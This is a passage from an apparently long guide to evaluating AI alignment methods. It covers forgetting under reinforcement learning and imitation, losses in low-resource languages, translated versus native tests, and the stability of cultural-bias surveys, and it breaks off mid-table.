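| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These gaps probably overstate the difference between the methods, since Joshi and colleagues found a gentler imitation setting that removed the 38.5-point drop. The paper's other experiments are better evidence about the cause. They suggest that the difference comes mainly from training on the model's own current answers. In most cases, removing the drift penalty from reinforcement learning or using a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm made little difference to how much the model forgot. Imitation also caused little forgetting when the model wrote fresh training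 answers at the start of each pass through the data, but answers written only once, by the starting model, did not give the same protection.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the benefit by arguing that a model that learns from its own answers tends to find a solution close to where it started. They tested this with a small network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so there were many correct solutions. When they calculated the correct solution closest to the starting network and trained the network to imitate it, the network forgot less than with reinforcement learning. Training on answers from a network that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning itself. In this experiment, the choice of training answers mattered more than the algorithm.

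For language models, KL divergence from the starting model only partly predicts forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of 0.52 between the two. When Llama 3.2 1B learned MMLU, imitating its own earlier answers gave a KL of 39.3 and a drop of 34.6 points, while imitating the larger model gave a higher KL, 48.4, but a smaller drop, 28.9. The choice of teacher also affects forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. That second Qwen model also beat the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond.

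These results don't show that RLHF preserves capabilities by default. RLHF also trains on the model's own answers, yet InstructGPT got worse at reading comprehension and translation. In a simulation in *Retaining by Doing*, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting once the target behaviour was far enough from the starting model's. Most of these experiments also rewarded answers that a program can check, not answers that people prefer.

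The timing of a test can also matter. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of fictional biographies and then on new ones that resembled only the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered although those people never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. In their explanation, the new facts first shift the model's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which hides the old facts but leaves them distinguishable from one another. Once the model has learned the new facts, a step in the network that rescales the representations reverses most of the shift. Smaller changes to individual facts' representations keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss.

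Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by subtracting the shared push, which eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. A test at one checkpoint could measure the model at the lowest point of such a collapse or after the recovery, so a comparison of two methods should include several checkpoints from each run.

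## Test other languages, including low-resource ones

Most alignment data is in English, but training on it changes the whole model, so it can raise or lower ability in languages the data barely contains. In an early attempt to measure this, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared four open chat models from 2023 with their earlier checkpoints in nine languages. On TyDiQA, which tests whether a model can find answers in a passage, two of the models improved in most languages. Zephyr's scores fell significantly in six of the nine, and all four models got worse in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%.

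The mix of languages in the training demonstrations is a likely explanation. The developers of Tülu, one of the models that improved, meant its demonstrations to be in English, but about 13% were in other languages, and only 71 of some 1.3 million were in Bengali. Zephyr's demonstrations were 99.9% English. But Ryan and colleagues worked with released models, so they couldn't change the mix and see whether the Bengali loss disappeared.

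They also found differences within English. Their test used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word, and the model had to guess the word. Before alignment, the models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. After training on demonstrations, one Mistral model gained 29.3 points on the American transcripts, 20.3 on the Nigerian and 15.2 on the Indian. No dialect's score fell, but the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 across the models. Preference training changed the results much less than training on demonstrations did, which is another reason to test the checkpoint from just before preference training.

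### Ask the same questions before and after

1. Run language identification software on the alignment data to find out which languages it really contains. As Tülu shows, the description of a dataset can be wrong.
2. Choose test languages that appear in the data and others that don't, with different scripts and different amounts of text online. Include English even if the training is in other languages.
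3. Give the starting model and every trained model the same questions in each language, with the same prompts and marking rules.
4. Calculate the fall in each language and compare it with the fall in English.
5. Do all of this for the baseline too, at the same alignment gain.

Evaluators need the raw results for each language as well as the comparison with English. Suppose RLHF lowers scores by 1 point in English and 6 in Swahili, while a new method lowers them by 4 in English and 6 in Swahili. The gap between the two drops has shrunk from 5 points to 2, but Swahili speakers are no better off.

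The tests have to cover a wide range of tasks as well as languages. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train nine small models on puzzles that a program can mark, in one of 11 languages at a time. The gains carried over well to other languages. On French puzzles, for example, training in Spanish raised scores by 24.6 points, almost as much as training in French (25.6 points).

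But after training in a single language, Qwen3-4B's scores on hard mathematics in other languages fell by an average of 20.7 points, while its scores on easy mathematics rose by 0.5. In the training language, its scores on hard mathematics fell by 15.7 points. Training in Swahili or Telugu also greatly lowered the Qwen3 assistant models' scores on new puzzles with English content, although scores on those puzzles held up in the training language. Testing only in the training language would have caught the loss in hard mathematics but missed the loss on the puzzles, and testing only easy mathematics could have missed both. The study used one seed per run, no drift penalty and no human preferences, so RLHF may not cause losses of this size.

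Methods that train on other languages may therefore worsen a model's performance in English. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), which transfers preferences from English to other languages, sensibly checks for this with the English version of AlpacaEval, but a chat score could miss a loss like the one in hard mathematics.

### Measure the loss against what the model could lose

Suppose that on a four-option test English falls from 70% to 68% and Swahili from 35% to 31%. The falls are 2 and 4 points, which may not sound very different. But guessing scores 25%, so the Swahili score had only 10 points to lose. A better measure is

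share kept = (after − chance) / (before − chance)

English keeps 43/45 of its margin over chance, or 96%. Swahili keeps 6/10, or 60%.

A language that starts at 25%, the score expected from guessing, can't show a loss. A results table should mark it as untestable, because readers could take a drop of zero as evidence that the training did no harm. The share of the above-chance margin that a model keeps is also unreliable when that margin is small. On a test of 500 questions, random variation typically moves a score of 35% by about 2 points, a fifth of the margin in the Swahili example. Easier questions help because the model starts further above chance, which leaves more room to measure a loss. Questions without answer options also help because guessing then scores close to zero.

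This floor effect can reverse a finding. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested models' grammar in 101 languages, using pairs of sentences such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains" instead of "remain". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table averages the scores of the largest model from each of six families, before and after all post-training. The last column is calculated from these averages.

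| Text in a large web crawl | Languages | Before | After | Fall in points | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 3.3 | 7% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9 | 89.9 | 3.9 | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2 | 79.0 | 4.2 | 13% |
| 10 million or less | 36 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 2.8 | 18% |

In points, the languages with the least text seem to suffer least. As a share of what the models knew, they suffer most.

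Lower initial confidence in these languages would not fully explain why the models lost more right answers in them. When Chen and Jumelet compared pairs on which the model had originally preferred the right sentence by the same margin, the odds of losing the right answer were still 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the bottom group as in the top one.

It is less clear how much of the overall fall is real. The models were given plain text before post-training, but the finished ones were given the same sentences in a chat format. For Gemma 4 31B, the fall was 9.5 points with this method but only 2.1 when the model was asked which of two sentences was grammatical. The bottom group also contains dead languages such as Gothic. The test covers only grammatical agreement, mostly between subject and verb. It was run after all post-training was complete, so it can't show what preference training contributed.

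### Separate understanding, writing and choice of language

A model can understand a Swahili question but answer it in clumsy Swahili, or in good English. These are different problems, and a single score tends to combine them or miss one.

Multiple-choice tests can miss changes in a model's written answers, including larger losses in low-resource languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many languages, fell by less than 0.006 (0.6 points) after refusal training. But the 8-billion-parameter model's written answers lost more correctness and fluency in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. For the 70-billion-parameter model, most training runs made written answers more fluent but less correct, and correctness again fell most in low-resource languages.

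The best way to measure writing quality is to ask native speakers about fluency alone. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, did this for Norwegian. They started from one pretrained model and one set of prompts, and compared two kinds of training:

- imitation of answers that a machine had translated from English
- reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, with another model as judge

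Five native speakers each compared 300 pairs of answers, which took them 15 to 20 hours. The model that learned from its own answers won 67.5% of its comparisons with the other model, counting ties as half. The speakers rated about a third of those pairs equally fluent, so the contest was fairly close. The model that served as judge wrote poor Norwegian, and its own answers lost 91.8% of the time when they were included in the comparisons. Its lack of fluency didn't seem to matter, because it only scored answers and didn't add clumsy sentences of its own to the training data.

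Samuel and colleagues also trained an automatic fluency scorer, which matched the native speakers' preference 85.5% of the time when they shared one. The model scored 87.5% early in reinforcement learning and about 93% later. The early score was lower because the model still answered some prompts in English, as it had learned to do from 1,000 English demonstrations, and not because its Norwegian was poor.

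It is best to check which language each answer is in before marking it. Suppose a model answers 100 Swahili questions in Swahili and gets 60 right. After training it still gets 60 right, but 18 of those answers are in English. The score is still 60 if answers in any language count, but it falls to 42 if they must be in Swahili. Both scores are useful, because the first measures knowledge and the second measures what a Swahili speaker can use.

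*CC-Tuning* (2025) detects answers in the wrong language with a free fastText model that recognizes 176 languages. The model doesn't cover most of the world's languages, and any such tool can misidentify very short answers, so speakers of the tested languages should check a sample.

When a model switches to the wrong language, it can often still continue in the right one. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found that at points where Qwen3-8B was liable to switch, a token in the right language was among its three most probable choices 99.29% of the time, so blocking the wrong languages at those points may be enough. Retraining can also fix the problem, but it can reduce accuracy on other tasks. *TLPO* (2026) reports that supervised training against wrong-language answers caused the largest drop, while DPO and ORPO were a compromise. The paper's own method, which adjusts individual tokens, kept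 accuracy close to the starting model's.

### Use both translated and native tests

Translated tests use the same questions in every language, which makes it easier to compare drops in scores across languages. Native tests use questions that people wrote in the language being tested.

| Test | Source of the questions | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Global MMLU | translations of the English MMLU exam | much local knowledge |
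| Belebele | the same passages and questions in 122 language variants | local knowledge and writing |
| INCLUDE | local exams in many languages | a direct comparison between languages, since the questions differ |
| TyDiQA | questions that speakers wrote in each language | a direct comparison between languages, and most languages |
| IrokoBench | human translations of English tests into African languages | much African subject matter |
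| AfriSenti | social media posts in African languages, with labels for sentiment | knowledge, reasoning and writing |

Bad translations make a question harder both before and after training, so they don't by themselves lower the score after training. They are a bigger problem when the alignment data is also translated. The model could then learn translated phrasing and score higher on Global MMLU without getting better at understanding text written by speakers of the language.

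Translated tests can give different results from tests written directly in each language. Ryan and colleagues also ran Belebele, which is translated, in the nine TyDiQA languages, and none of their models got significantly worse in any of them, not even Zephyr. If they had used only Belebele, they would have missed the loss they found with TyDiQA. However, Belebele only required the models to pick a letter, while TyDiQA required them to produce the answer, so the format may explain the different results as well as the translation does.

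A sensible minimum is one translated test for comparing languages and one native test for each language the paper makes a claim about. If a language has no native test, the researchers may have to commission a small one.

### Does training on translated data cause the loss?

Many developers who lack data in a language translate English data into it. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, May 2026) tested this practice. The team translated 20,000 English examples into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and trained two models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, in several ways. These included imitating the dataset's answers and using DPO on the model's own answers. For DPO, the model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. The team then paired the best answer with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average.

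The table shows the lowest and highest changes among the seven languages (including English) when each model trained on all of them together. Each language's score is the average of three to seven tests.

| Training | EuroLLM-9B | aya-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the dataset's answers | −9.9 to −3.8 | −11.3 to −3.8 |
| Imitating the model's own best answers | −2.7 to +5.0 | −10.5 to −4.5 |
| DPO on the model's own answers | −1.3 to +1.2 | −0.5 to +0.6 |

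Across all 28 cases, including the runs on single languages, DPO raised the score in 17 and lowered it in 10, never by more than 1.3 points. (The paper's text reports 11 gains for aya-3B, but its table shows 7.) EuroLLM showed the same pattern in three languages outside the training data. Imitation lowered its score by 5.7 points in Norwegian, 8.2 in Portuguese and 5.2 in Swedish, while DPO raised it by up to half a point.

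The gap between imitation and DPO may be due in large part to the training settings, so it doesn't show that preference training protects other languages. The imitation runs used a learning rate 40 times as high as the DPO runs, and Joshi and colleagues found that gentler imitation can remove even a very large loss.

Comparisons between the imitation runs are more informative, because those runs share a learning rate. EuroLLM lost far less when it imitated its own answers than when it imitated the dataset's, but the source of the answers made little difference for aya-3B. Translation itself also seems to do some harm. EuroLLM's Danish score fell by 1.2 points after it imitated the English originals and by 5.3 after it imitated the Danish translations. The translations did worse than the originals in five of the six languages, all except French.

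Results in *CM-Align* (2025) point the other way. Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics problems in English and on translations into Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian. Imitating the translated solutions raised the average score over ten languages from 58.8% to 62.6%. Among the five languages without training data, scores rose by 6.4 points in Bengali and 1.6 in Swahili, and fell only in Thai, by 0.8 points, or two questions on a 250-question test.

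Both results can be right. *CM-Align* measured the skill it was teaching, with solutions that were all correct, so its figures are closer to an alignment gain than to a capability loss. *CROCO* used general instructions and mostly tested other abilities. Translated data may well teach mathematics in Bengali while damaging other abilities, and a single study would have to run both kinds of test to find out.

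Another reason for caution is that few ability tests would detect a drop in fluency like the one Samuel and colleagues found in Norwegian. When they used translated answers only in the short stage before reinforcement learning, the final fluency score fell from 94.2% to 91.0%.

### English preferences and scarce labels

Translated preference pairs have similar problems. *CAPO* (2025) warns that they often carry over quirks and biases from the source language and may not reflect what speakers of the target language prefer. Several teams have tried to avoid translating the answers.

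In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the reward implicit in any DPO-trained model, β · log(π/π₀). They took a model with English preference training and had it answer prompts in Spanish, Russian, German and French. They then scored each answer as a reply to the *English* version of the prompt, since the reward had been reliable for English prompts, and trained on the best and worst answers. The resulting choices matched GPT-4o's 61% to 69% of the time in the four languages, and 71% in English. Translating the answers into English before scoring them reduced agreement to between 46% and 48%, slightly below chance.

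After two rounds, the average win rate had risen by 12.7 points, or by 6.0 when corrected for answer length. Longer answers may therefore account for much of the apparent gain. Model judges are also less reliable in many languages.

Another approach uses very few local labels. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) train a model on preferences in several languages so that a few further updates will adapt it to a new one. With only 100 preference pairs in the new language, this improved win rates by up to 33.4% over ordinary training. Their example of a low-resource language is Romanian, which has more than 20 million speakers and a lot of text online.

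The term "low-resource" needs checking in each paper. In Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, it mostly means having few labels. Their method trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations for up to 500 labelled pairs, then uses it to label about 50,000 more. The preference training used three standard English datasets. The researchers used African languages only to test whether activations reveal a text's sentiment. Scores were 70% or higher in most of these languages but only 58% to 60% in Amharic.

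There is little evidence about preference training in languages with very little text. *CROCO* includes Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, and DPO won in all four, but only model judges scored the answers, so the effect on the models' abilities is unknown. Chen and Jumelet place Welsh in their third group, well above the 36 languages with the least text. Mathematics scores exist for Swahili and Bengali, but they are weak evidence of whether a model can still explain a tenancy agreement or write a decent letter. Good results in Norwegian or Romanian support claims about those languages, but a paper should test some low-resource languages before mentioning them as a group in its abstract.

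## Choose tests of cultural bias that give stable answers

A model could keep all its ability in Swahili and still give Kenyan users advice that suits Americans, so a claim about cultural bias needs tests of its own. There are four main kinds. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, review examples of each:

| Kind of test | Example | Coverage | Source of the questions or answers | What a good score supports |
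|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | BLEnD | 16 countries and regions, 13 languages | local people answered shared question templates | the model knows everyday facts about a named country |
| Value surveys | World Values Survey | 55 countries, 80 languages | interviewers recorded people's answers | the model's stated opinions resemble a population's |
| Judgments about norms | TaarofBench | Persian politeness rituals | role-play scenarios | the model recognizes when a custom applies |
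| Open-ended tasks | CaLMQA | 23 languages | questions from web forums | the model can write a useful answer, if the marking is sound |

Another open-ended test, in *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), compares models' descriptions of nine places with what people there consider important in their culture.

A model can match a survey by accident. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer a 24-question values survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers for nearly every country fell close to the middle. The models matched India's real scores best, mainly because Indian respondents are near the middle too. A training method that pushed answers toward the middle would therefore seem to improve a model's alignment with India.

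### When the format matters more than the country

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether survey scores reflect the model or how the questions are asked. The researchers took 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had already answered and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They converted each question's four options to a scale from 0 to 1, on which the standard deviation between countries was 0.114.

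The team then reversed the order of the options and had the models reply with either a number or the option's text. Neither change should matter, but every model's answers shifted significantly, and the average shift was often larger than 0.114. A paper could therefore report that a model had moved towards another country's opinions when only the order of the options had changed.

A hiring task gave similar results without any direct questions about values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, which produced 600 pairs across six cultural dimensions. The models rated the letters while the team varied four things:

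- whether the model compared two letters or rated each one separately
- whether it had to give reasons
- whether the rating scale had four, five or six points
- whether the prompt cast it as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach

Ratings shifted significantly in 14 of the 24 combinations of dimension and change. Asking for reasons had a very large effect on ratings of letters with a long-term or short-term outlook, but almost no effect on ratings of letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy.

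Khan and colleagues call these results a failure of *stability*, the assumption that a cultural score is a property of the model, not the test. Two other common assumptions also failed.

*Extrapolability* is the assumption that if a model matches a culture on a few issues, it will match it on others. In one study, models answered a values survey as residents of 65 countries, and researchers grouped the countries by their scores on six dimensions. Groupings based on only a few dimensions agreed with the grouping based on all six little better than chance. Real people's answers gave the same result, so the problem is generalizing from a few topics, whoever answers.

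The other failed assumption is that prompting can reliably steer models. When the team asked the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Using software to optimize the prompts on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.9.

Some of that distance may be unavoidable. Country figures in surveys are usually averages over many people, and a single choice on a four-point scale can't equal an average of 0.5. The nearest option is 0.17 away, which is more than the between-country spread of 0.114. Some evidence about steering is more encouraging. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five open models and found that optimized prompts moved answers closer to the target culture than hand-written ones did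 in most settings.

The last experiment by Khan and colleagues shows that adding one answer option can change a conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in pairs. When GPT-4o had to favour one country, its answers ranked the countries. When it could also answer "no preference", it did so every time, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

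Whether a neutral option or a forced choice is better depends on how people will use the model. A model that shortlists job applicants has to choose between people, whereas a chatbot can usually decline. A neutral option lets a model trained not to offend avoid choosing, while a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a ranking. Running both versions takes little extra work.

### How to get more from surveys

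Khan and colleagues don't dismiss surveys altogether, and later studies suggest ways to improve them. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently four model families answered when the presentation changed. On a scale where 1 means the same answer every time, consistency averaged 0.91 when the team paraphrased the instructions but only 0.41 when they reordered the options. Surveys of values and politics also got less consistent answers than questions with correct answers (0.79 against 0.85). Researchers who test many paraphrases but never reorder the options will therefore overestimate how reliable their results are.

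It also helps to let the model reason before answering, and to sample many answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four small models with people on 143 World Values Survey questions, using the average squared difference between their answers. For a Mistral model that reasoned first, the difference from US respondents was 0.188 when it gave only its most probable answer, and 0.022 with sampling. That change of 0.166 is more than twice the difference between Germans and Iranians, which was 0.069.

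The 0.022 result makes the Mistral model's answers look more human than they were. People's opinions tend to be linked, so that someone's views on religion help to predict their views on family life, but the model's answers were linked much more rigidly. Libovický recommends dozens of samples and more than one measure of distance, including one that compares these links.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) propose a simple check for each model and question:

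noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated samples + spread over rewordings) / spread between models

A ratio above 1 means that noise is larger than the differences the survey is meant to detect. With 12 models and ten questions, the ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 usable cases, or 42%. This included six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and one for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the method couldn't capture Claude's sampling noise. Even a question with a low ratio across the models can be unstable for one of them. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude gave a different answer than it gave to the standard wording in 25 of 29 rewordings.

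Rewording a question can also make its answers noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad reworded a question about the importance of God because one model refused to answer it, and the new version became the noisiest question in the survey. Restoring the official wording lowered its typical ratio from 1.45 to 0.95. The versions tested should therefore always include the official wording.

### Newer models are steadier on some tasks

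In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a sure payment or a coin toss for 20 tokens, and varied how the offers were presented. Across five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the choices generally became more stable. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed their choices. Claude Opus 5 was less steady, and its valuation of the coin toss changed by about 1.5 tokens when it was shown all the offers together instead of one at a time.

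This is weak evidence about culture. Mikaelson and colleagues think the newer models are steadier because they calculate the average payoff, but a model can't use that calculation to decide whether an adult son should move away from his parents.

Studies closer to values have mixed results. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), paraphrasing a question changed fewer than 9% of three leading models' clinical choices, compared with 3% when the same question was repeated. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), eight models answered five versions of each dilemma, and 31% to 43% of these sets included at least one dissenting answer. Every set also had a majority choice, but this says little about stability because each dilemma offers a choice between two values, so at least three of the five answers have to agree.

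Models that give more stable answers may not answer more like people do. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the value profiles of earlier and smaller Qwen models were scattered and partly overlapped with people's, while those of later and larger models formed tight clusters.

Comparisons between models seem more stable than their scores. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 224 scenarios, each with two defensible options. The models chose the option that favoured secular values or personal freedom 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf, and 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. The models' overall ranking stayed fairly similar between the two roles.

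That helps when comparing two training methods, but only up to a point, because models in the middle of the ranking moved by 9 to 14 places and two models trained from the same checkpoint will probably be close together. The team also kept the options in a fixed order and didn't test rewordings. Where they could classify the options, the secular or freedom-favouring one came second 91.5% of the time, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look more secular than it is.

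### Stated values and behaviour

A stable survey answer can be a poor predictor of how a model behaves. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as tradition and self-direction. The models then chose between possible actions in 3,000 dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. The correlation between the values a model stated and the values behind its choices averaged only 0.32. It was 0.41 for 47 American participants, so people show a similar gap.

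The dilemmas were also less sensitive to wording than the questionnaire. Five versions of the prompt changed the questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average and the dilemma results by 2.5%. But the ten models' choices in the dilemmas were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Such a test may be stable because it barely responds to differences between models. If so, it could easily miss a real effect of training.

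Choosing from a list is still not the same as writing an answer. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how well three models' answers fitted documented behaviour in English-speaking countries and elsewhere:

| Model | Gap in multiple choice | Gap in free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 7.9 points | 21.8 points |
| Gemma | −1.4 points | 26.3 points |
| Qwen | 11.2 points | 23.6 points |

Of the three models, Gemma had the largest bias towards English-speaking countries in its own writing, although its multiple-choice results showed none. The models could often pick the option that described what people in a country do, even when they didn't produce that answer unprompted.

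### Trivia and clichés

Many tests of cultural bias are quizzes about countries. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "trivia-centered paradigm". It gives the example of Korean work emails, which often open with a remark about the season or the weather when the recipient is senior to the writer. A model could name every Korean holiday and still write an email that seems abrupt to a Korean manager. Oh and colleagues also think questionnaires miss a lot, and they want communities to help choose the test tasks.

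Branco and colleagues criticize BLEnD for reusing the same questions across countries, which produced a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in China. Other questions, such as what people do to celebrate New Year's Day in Greece, invite clichés. Datasets about history and literature avoid that problem, but their answers are widely available online, so they barely distinguish a model that specializes in a culture from one that doesn't.

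They also object to naming the country in the question, because real users seldom do. To show the difference, they had nine Portuguese students write questions in European Portuguese that don't mention Portugal, and kept 327 of the questions. They compared the results with those from a Portuguese version of BLEnD. Gervásio is a version of Llama with further training for Portuguese.

| Test and prompt | Llama 70B | Gervásio 70B |
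|---|---|---|
| New questions, no country given | 25.7% | 39.8% |
| New questions, told to assume Portugal | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| BLEnD in Portuguese, no extra instruction | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| BLEnD in Portuguese, told to assume Portugal | 51.3% | 53.5% |

Gervásio's 14-point lead disappears when both models are told that the questions are about Portugal. The extra training apparently made it more likely to interpret a Portuguese speaker's question as being about Portugal, without teaching it more about the country. BLEnD doesn't measure this change in default behaviour.

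The new dataset's guidelines favoured questions that ChatGPT and similar models got wrong, so low scores partly reflect how the questions were chosen. Many of the questions are still trivia, such as what year the republican revolution took place.

### What a test with ten prompts can show

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) used a more realistic test, asking models for advice. The ten prompts describe personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or whether to leave a degree that one's parents chose. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them for users from ten countries, giving 840 answers in total. Two model judges rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata subtracted a World Values Survey figure for the user's country from the rating.

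On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey figure. The paper attributes this 0.43-point gap to outdated stereotypes.

The survey figures can't support such precise claims. Only five survey questions serve as benchmarks for the ten dilemmas, so attitudes to divorce stand in for views on arranged marriage, and religion stands in for views on seeing a therapist. Japan scores exactly 5.00 on both questions. According to the paper, a 5.00 means the country's average is at the very end of the answer scale, but that would require every Japanese respondent to have given the same extreme answer. The 5.00 probably marks the country with the highest average. A judge's 5 means something else, so the difference between the two scores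 isn't meaningful.

This undermines the finding about Japan in particular. Advice to Japanese users scored 3.68 on average, almost the same as advice to Chinese users (3.65) and Mexican users (3.69). Japan stands out because of its survey figure, which averages 4.11, compared with 2.50 for China.

The scores are also rough. The two judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.575, so they shared only about a third of their variation. In nearly all the dilemmas, the user wants one thing and a family, employer or doctor expects another, so a model that simply sides with the user will look individualist. 840 answers to ten prompts are also much less informative than answers to 840 different prompts. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that conclusions about particular topics, such as marriage, are only suggestive.

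The audit gives better evidence when it compares answers without using the survey. Adding "I am from" and the country's name to prompts in the local language lowered the average individualism score from 3.94 to 3.74. The dilemmas, models and judges were the same in both cases. A study could compare two training methods in the same way, but it would need more dilemmas, because a 1-point change on two of the ten can move the average by 0.2.

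### A procedure

1. Use at least two kinds of test, and make one of them open-ended. For a claim about default behaviour, include questions that don't name a country.
2. Fix the questions, prompts and measures before training. Khan and colleagues recommend registering them publicly, as many social scientists now do.
3. Prepare several versions of each question: the official wording, a few paraphrases, different option orders, and versions with and without a neutral option. Sample each one many times.
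4. Hold back some topics. If family and religion questions guided the choice of training settings, report results on other topics, such as work and trust, separately.
5. Run every version on the starting model, the baseline and the new method, and count refusals separately.
6. Calculate the gain over the baseline for each wording, and check that the average gain is larger than the variation between wordings.

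The last step needs some care. Here are invented distances between three models' answers and a country's answers, where lower is better:

| Wording | Baseline | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.390 | 0.356 | 0.356 |

Both methods have an average gain of 0.034. Method A improves on the baseline with every wording, and its gains have a standard deviation of 0.011. Method B gets worse with two of the wordings, and its gains have a standard deviation of 0.083, so its average gain could easily be due to chance in which wordings were chosen. A test that used only wording 1 would have shown a gain of 0.12 for B and 0.03 for A.

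The baseline's distance varies by 0.18 depending on the prompt's wording. If a paper copies its baseline score from a study that used a different prompt, a gain as small as A's would be impossible to detect.

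## Report results by group as well as on average

An average over groups can look right because errors in opposite directions cancel. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size. In the first group 80% of people choose answer A, and in the second 20% do. A model answering as each group in turn gets them the wrong way round:

| | People choosing A | Model choosing A | Total variation (share of answers that would have to change) |
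|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second group | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A paper that reported only the last row would show a perfect match, although the model is badly wrong about both groups. A model that chose A half the time for everyone would also match the total perfectly but be off by 0.3 for each group.

Something similar happens in real results. In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) tested six models from 2024 or earlier on 12,000 Reddit posts in four languages. Each post contained a stereotype about gender, race or religion. Each model chose ten times between two versions of a post, for example one about women and one about men. A five-five split scores 0, and making the same choice every time scores 1.

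| | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.310 | 0.285 |
| Race | 0.305 | 0.323 |
| Religion | 0.330 | 0.350 |
| Average | 0.315 | 0.319 |

On average the two languages look almost identical. But Spanish scores higher on gender, and German scores higher on race and religion.

These differences are small, and Sun gives no margin of error across posts. The score also ignores direction, so a model that always picks the stereotype gets a score of 1, as does a model that always picks the opposite. A model that chose by coin toss would score 0.246 on average, close to the English average of 0.250. The audit therefore shows how an average can hide opposite patterns, but it doesn't show that models are more prejudiced in one language than another.

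Splitting results within a language by country matters too. The English posts were divided evenly between Canadian communities, where the score was 0.220, and Australian ones, where it was 0.279. That gap is nearly as large as the one between English and Spanish.

### One set of scores, several verdicts

The accuracy scores below are invented, but the numbers of questions come from *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

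| Country | Questions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
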